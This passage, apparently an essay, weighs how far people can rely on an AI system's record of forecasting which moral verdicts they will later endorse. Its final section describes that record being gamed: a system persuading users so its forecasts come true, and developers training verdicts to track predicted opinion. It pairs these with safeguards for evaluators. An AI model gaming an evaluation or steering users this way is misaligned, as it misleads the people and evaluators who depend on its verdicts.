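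The safest use of a forecasting record is to choose which verdicts people deliberate about, because people still make the moral decision. Deliberation is expensive, so organizers can't poll people on everything. Suppose an AI system has given 400 contested verdicts, 40 of which would win a majority after a good deliberative poll, and there is money for ten polls. Ten verdicts drawn at random would include about one of the 40. If half of the ten that the system ranks as most likely to win a majority would do so, polling on those ten would find five. But this would leave out the verdicts that the system predicts people will reject, and an eighteenth-century argument against slavery might have been among them. The organizers should therefore reserve a few of the ten polls for such verdicts, chosen at random.

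Provisional reliance goes further, because people act before they have reflected. The university could take octopus off the menu for a year and set a date on which students vote on it again. It seems important that the decision is easy to reverse, that the verdict and its reasons are public so people can argue with them, and that the arrangement ends unless people renew it. An argument quoted in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an online discussion about who should shape a future with advanced AI, supports this caution. It holds that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and would rather leave room for moral growth. The same reasoning applies to locking in an AI system's morals, even if the system has an excellent record.

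A good forecasting record is not enough to justify relying on a system's verdicts when the stakes are high. Even if the system forecasts endorsement correctly 80 percent of the time, its verdicts may be wrong more than 20 percent of the time. In decisions about war, the treatment of a minority or the rights of future people, mistakes can be impossible to undo, and those who would suffer from them may have had no part in the reflection. In such cases, the record could justify asking the system for objections and overlooked considerations, which people can then judge on their merits.

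A good forecasting record could count against a verdict that many people want to accept. Suppose an industry cites an AI system's opinion that octopus farming is fine, but the system also forecasts that support for farming will collapse once people learn how the animals live. That forecast is a good reason to delay building the farms, whatever one thinks of the system's moral judgment, because people will probably regret the investment.

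### When the record becomes a target

If a good forecasting record brings customers or influence, developers have a reason to improve the record itself. The forecasts may then become self-fulfilling, for example if a system persuades its users to agree with it. Developers can also invalidate the test without influencing anyone.

The simplest way to raise the endorsement rate is to change the verdicts. Suppose an AI system gives 100 verdicts, of which 80 are popular and 20 are contested. Ten years later, the 80 are still popular and 4 of the 20 have won a majority, so a majority endorses 84 of its verdicts. Now suppose the developer trains the next version to give verdicts that people will endorse. If the new version switches to the popular side on all 20 contested questions, a majority will endorse 96 of its verdicts after the same ten years. It looks much better than the old version but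 has lost the four verdicts on which the old one was ahead of public opinion.

A less crude system would use its forecasts to keep those four and switch only the other 16. People would then endorse all 100 verdicts. This would be impressive forecasting, but the verdicts would no longer be separate from the forecasts. A system trained this way would have condemned slavery only once it forecast that most people would. Its agreement with later opinion would not be evidence that its verdicts were based on good reasons, because it would agree with whatever people were going to think, even when they were wrong.

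Developers could also favor reflection procedures whose results are easy to forecast. If a system's forecasts are more accurate when participants read essays than when they visit farms, its developer has a reason to call reading essays the proper form of reflection. Independent researchers should therefore choose the procedures and draw new verdicts for every round, and the developer should not learn which verdicts are being tested until the forecasts are locked.

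It would also help to keep the outcomes of these tests out of the training that shapes a system's verdicts, though this will be hard to enforce because survey results are public and the next generation of models will be trained on text about them. After each round, researchers can ask the new version the old questions and compare its verdicts with its predecessor's. If most of the changes move towards the survey results, and few come with reasons the earlier version had missed, the new version has probably learned what people think, and its agreement with them should count for less.
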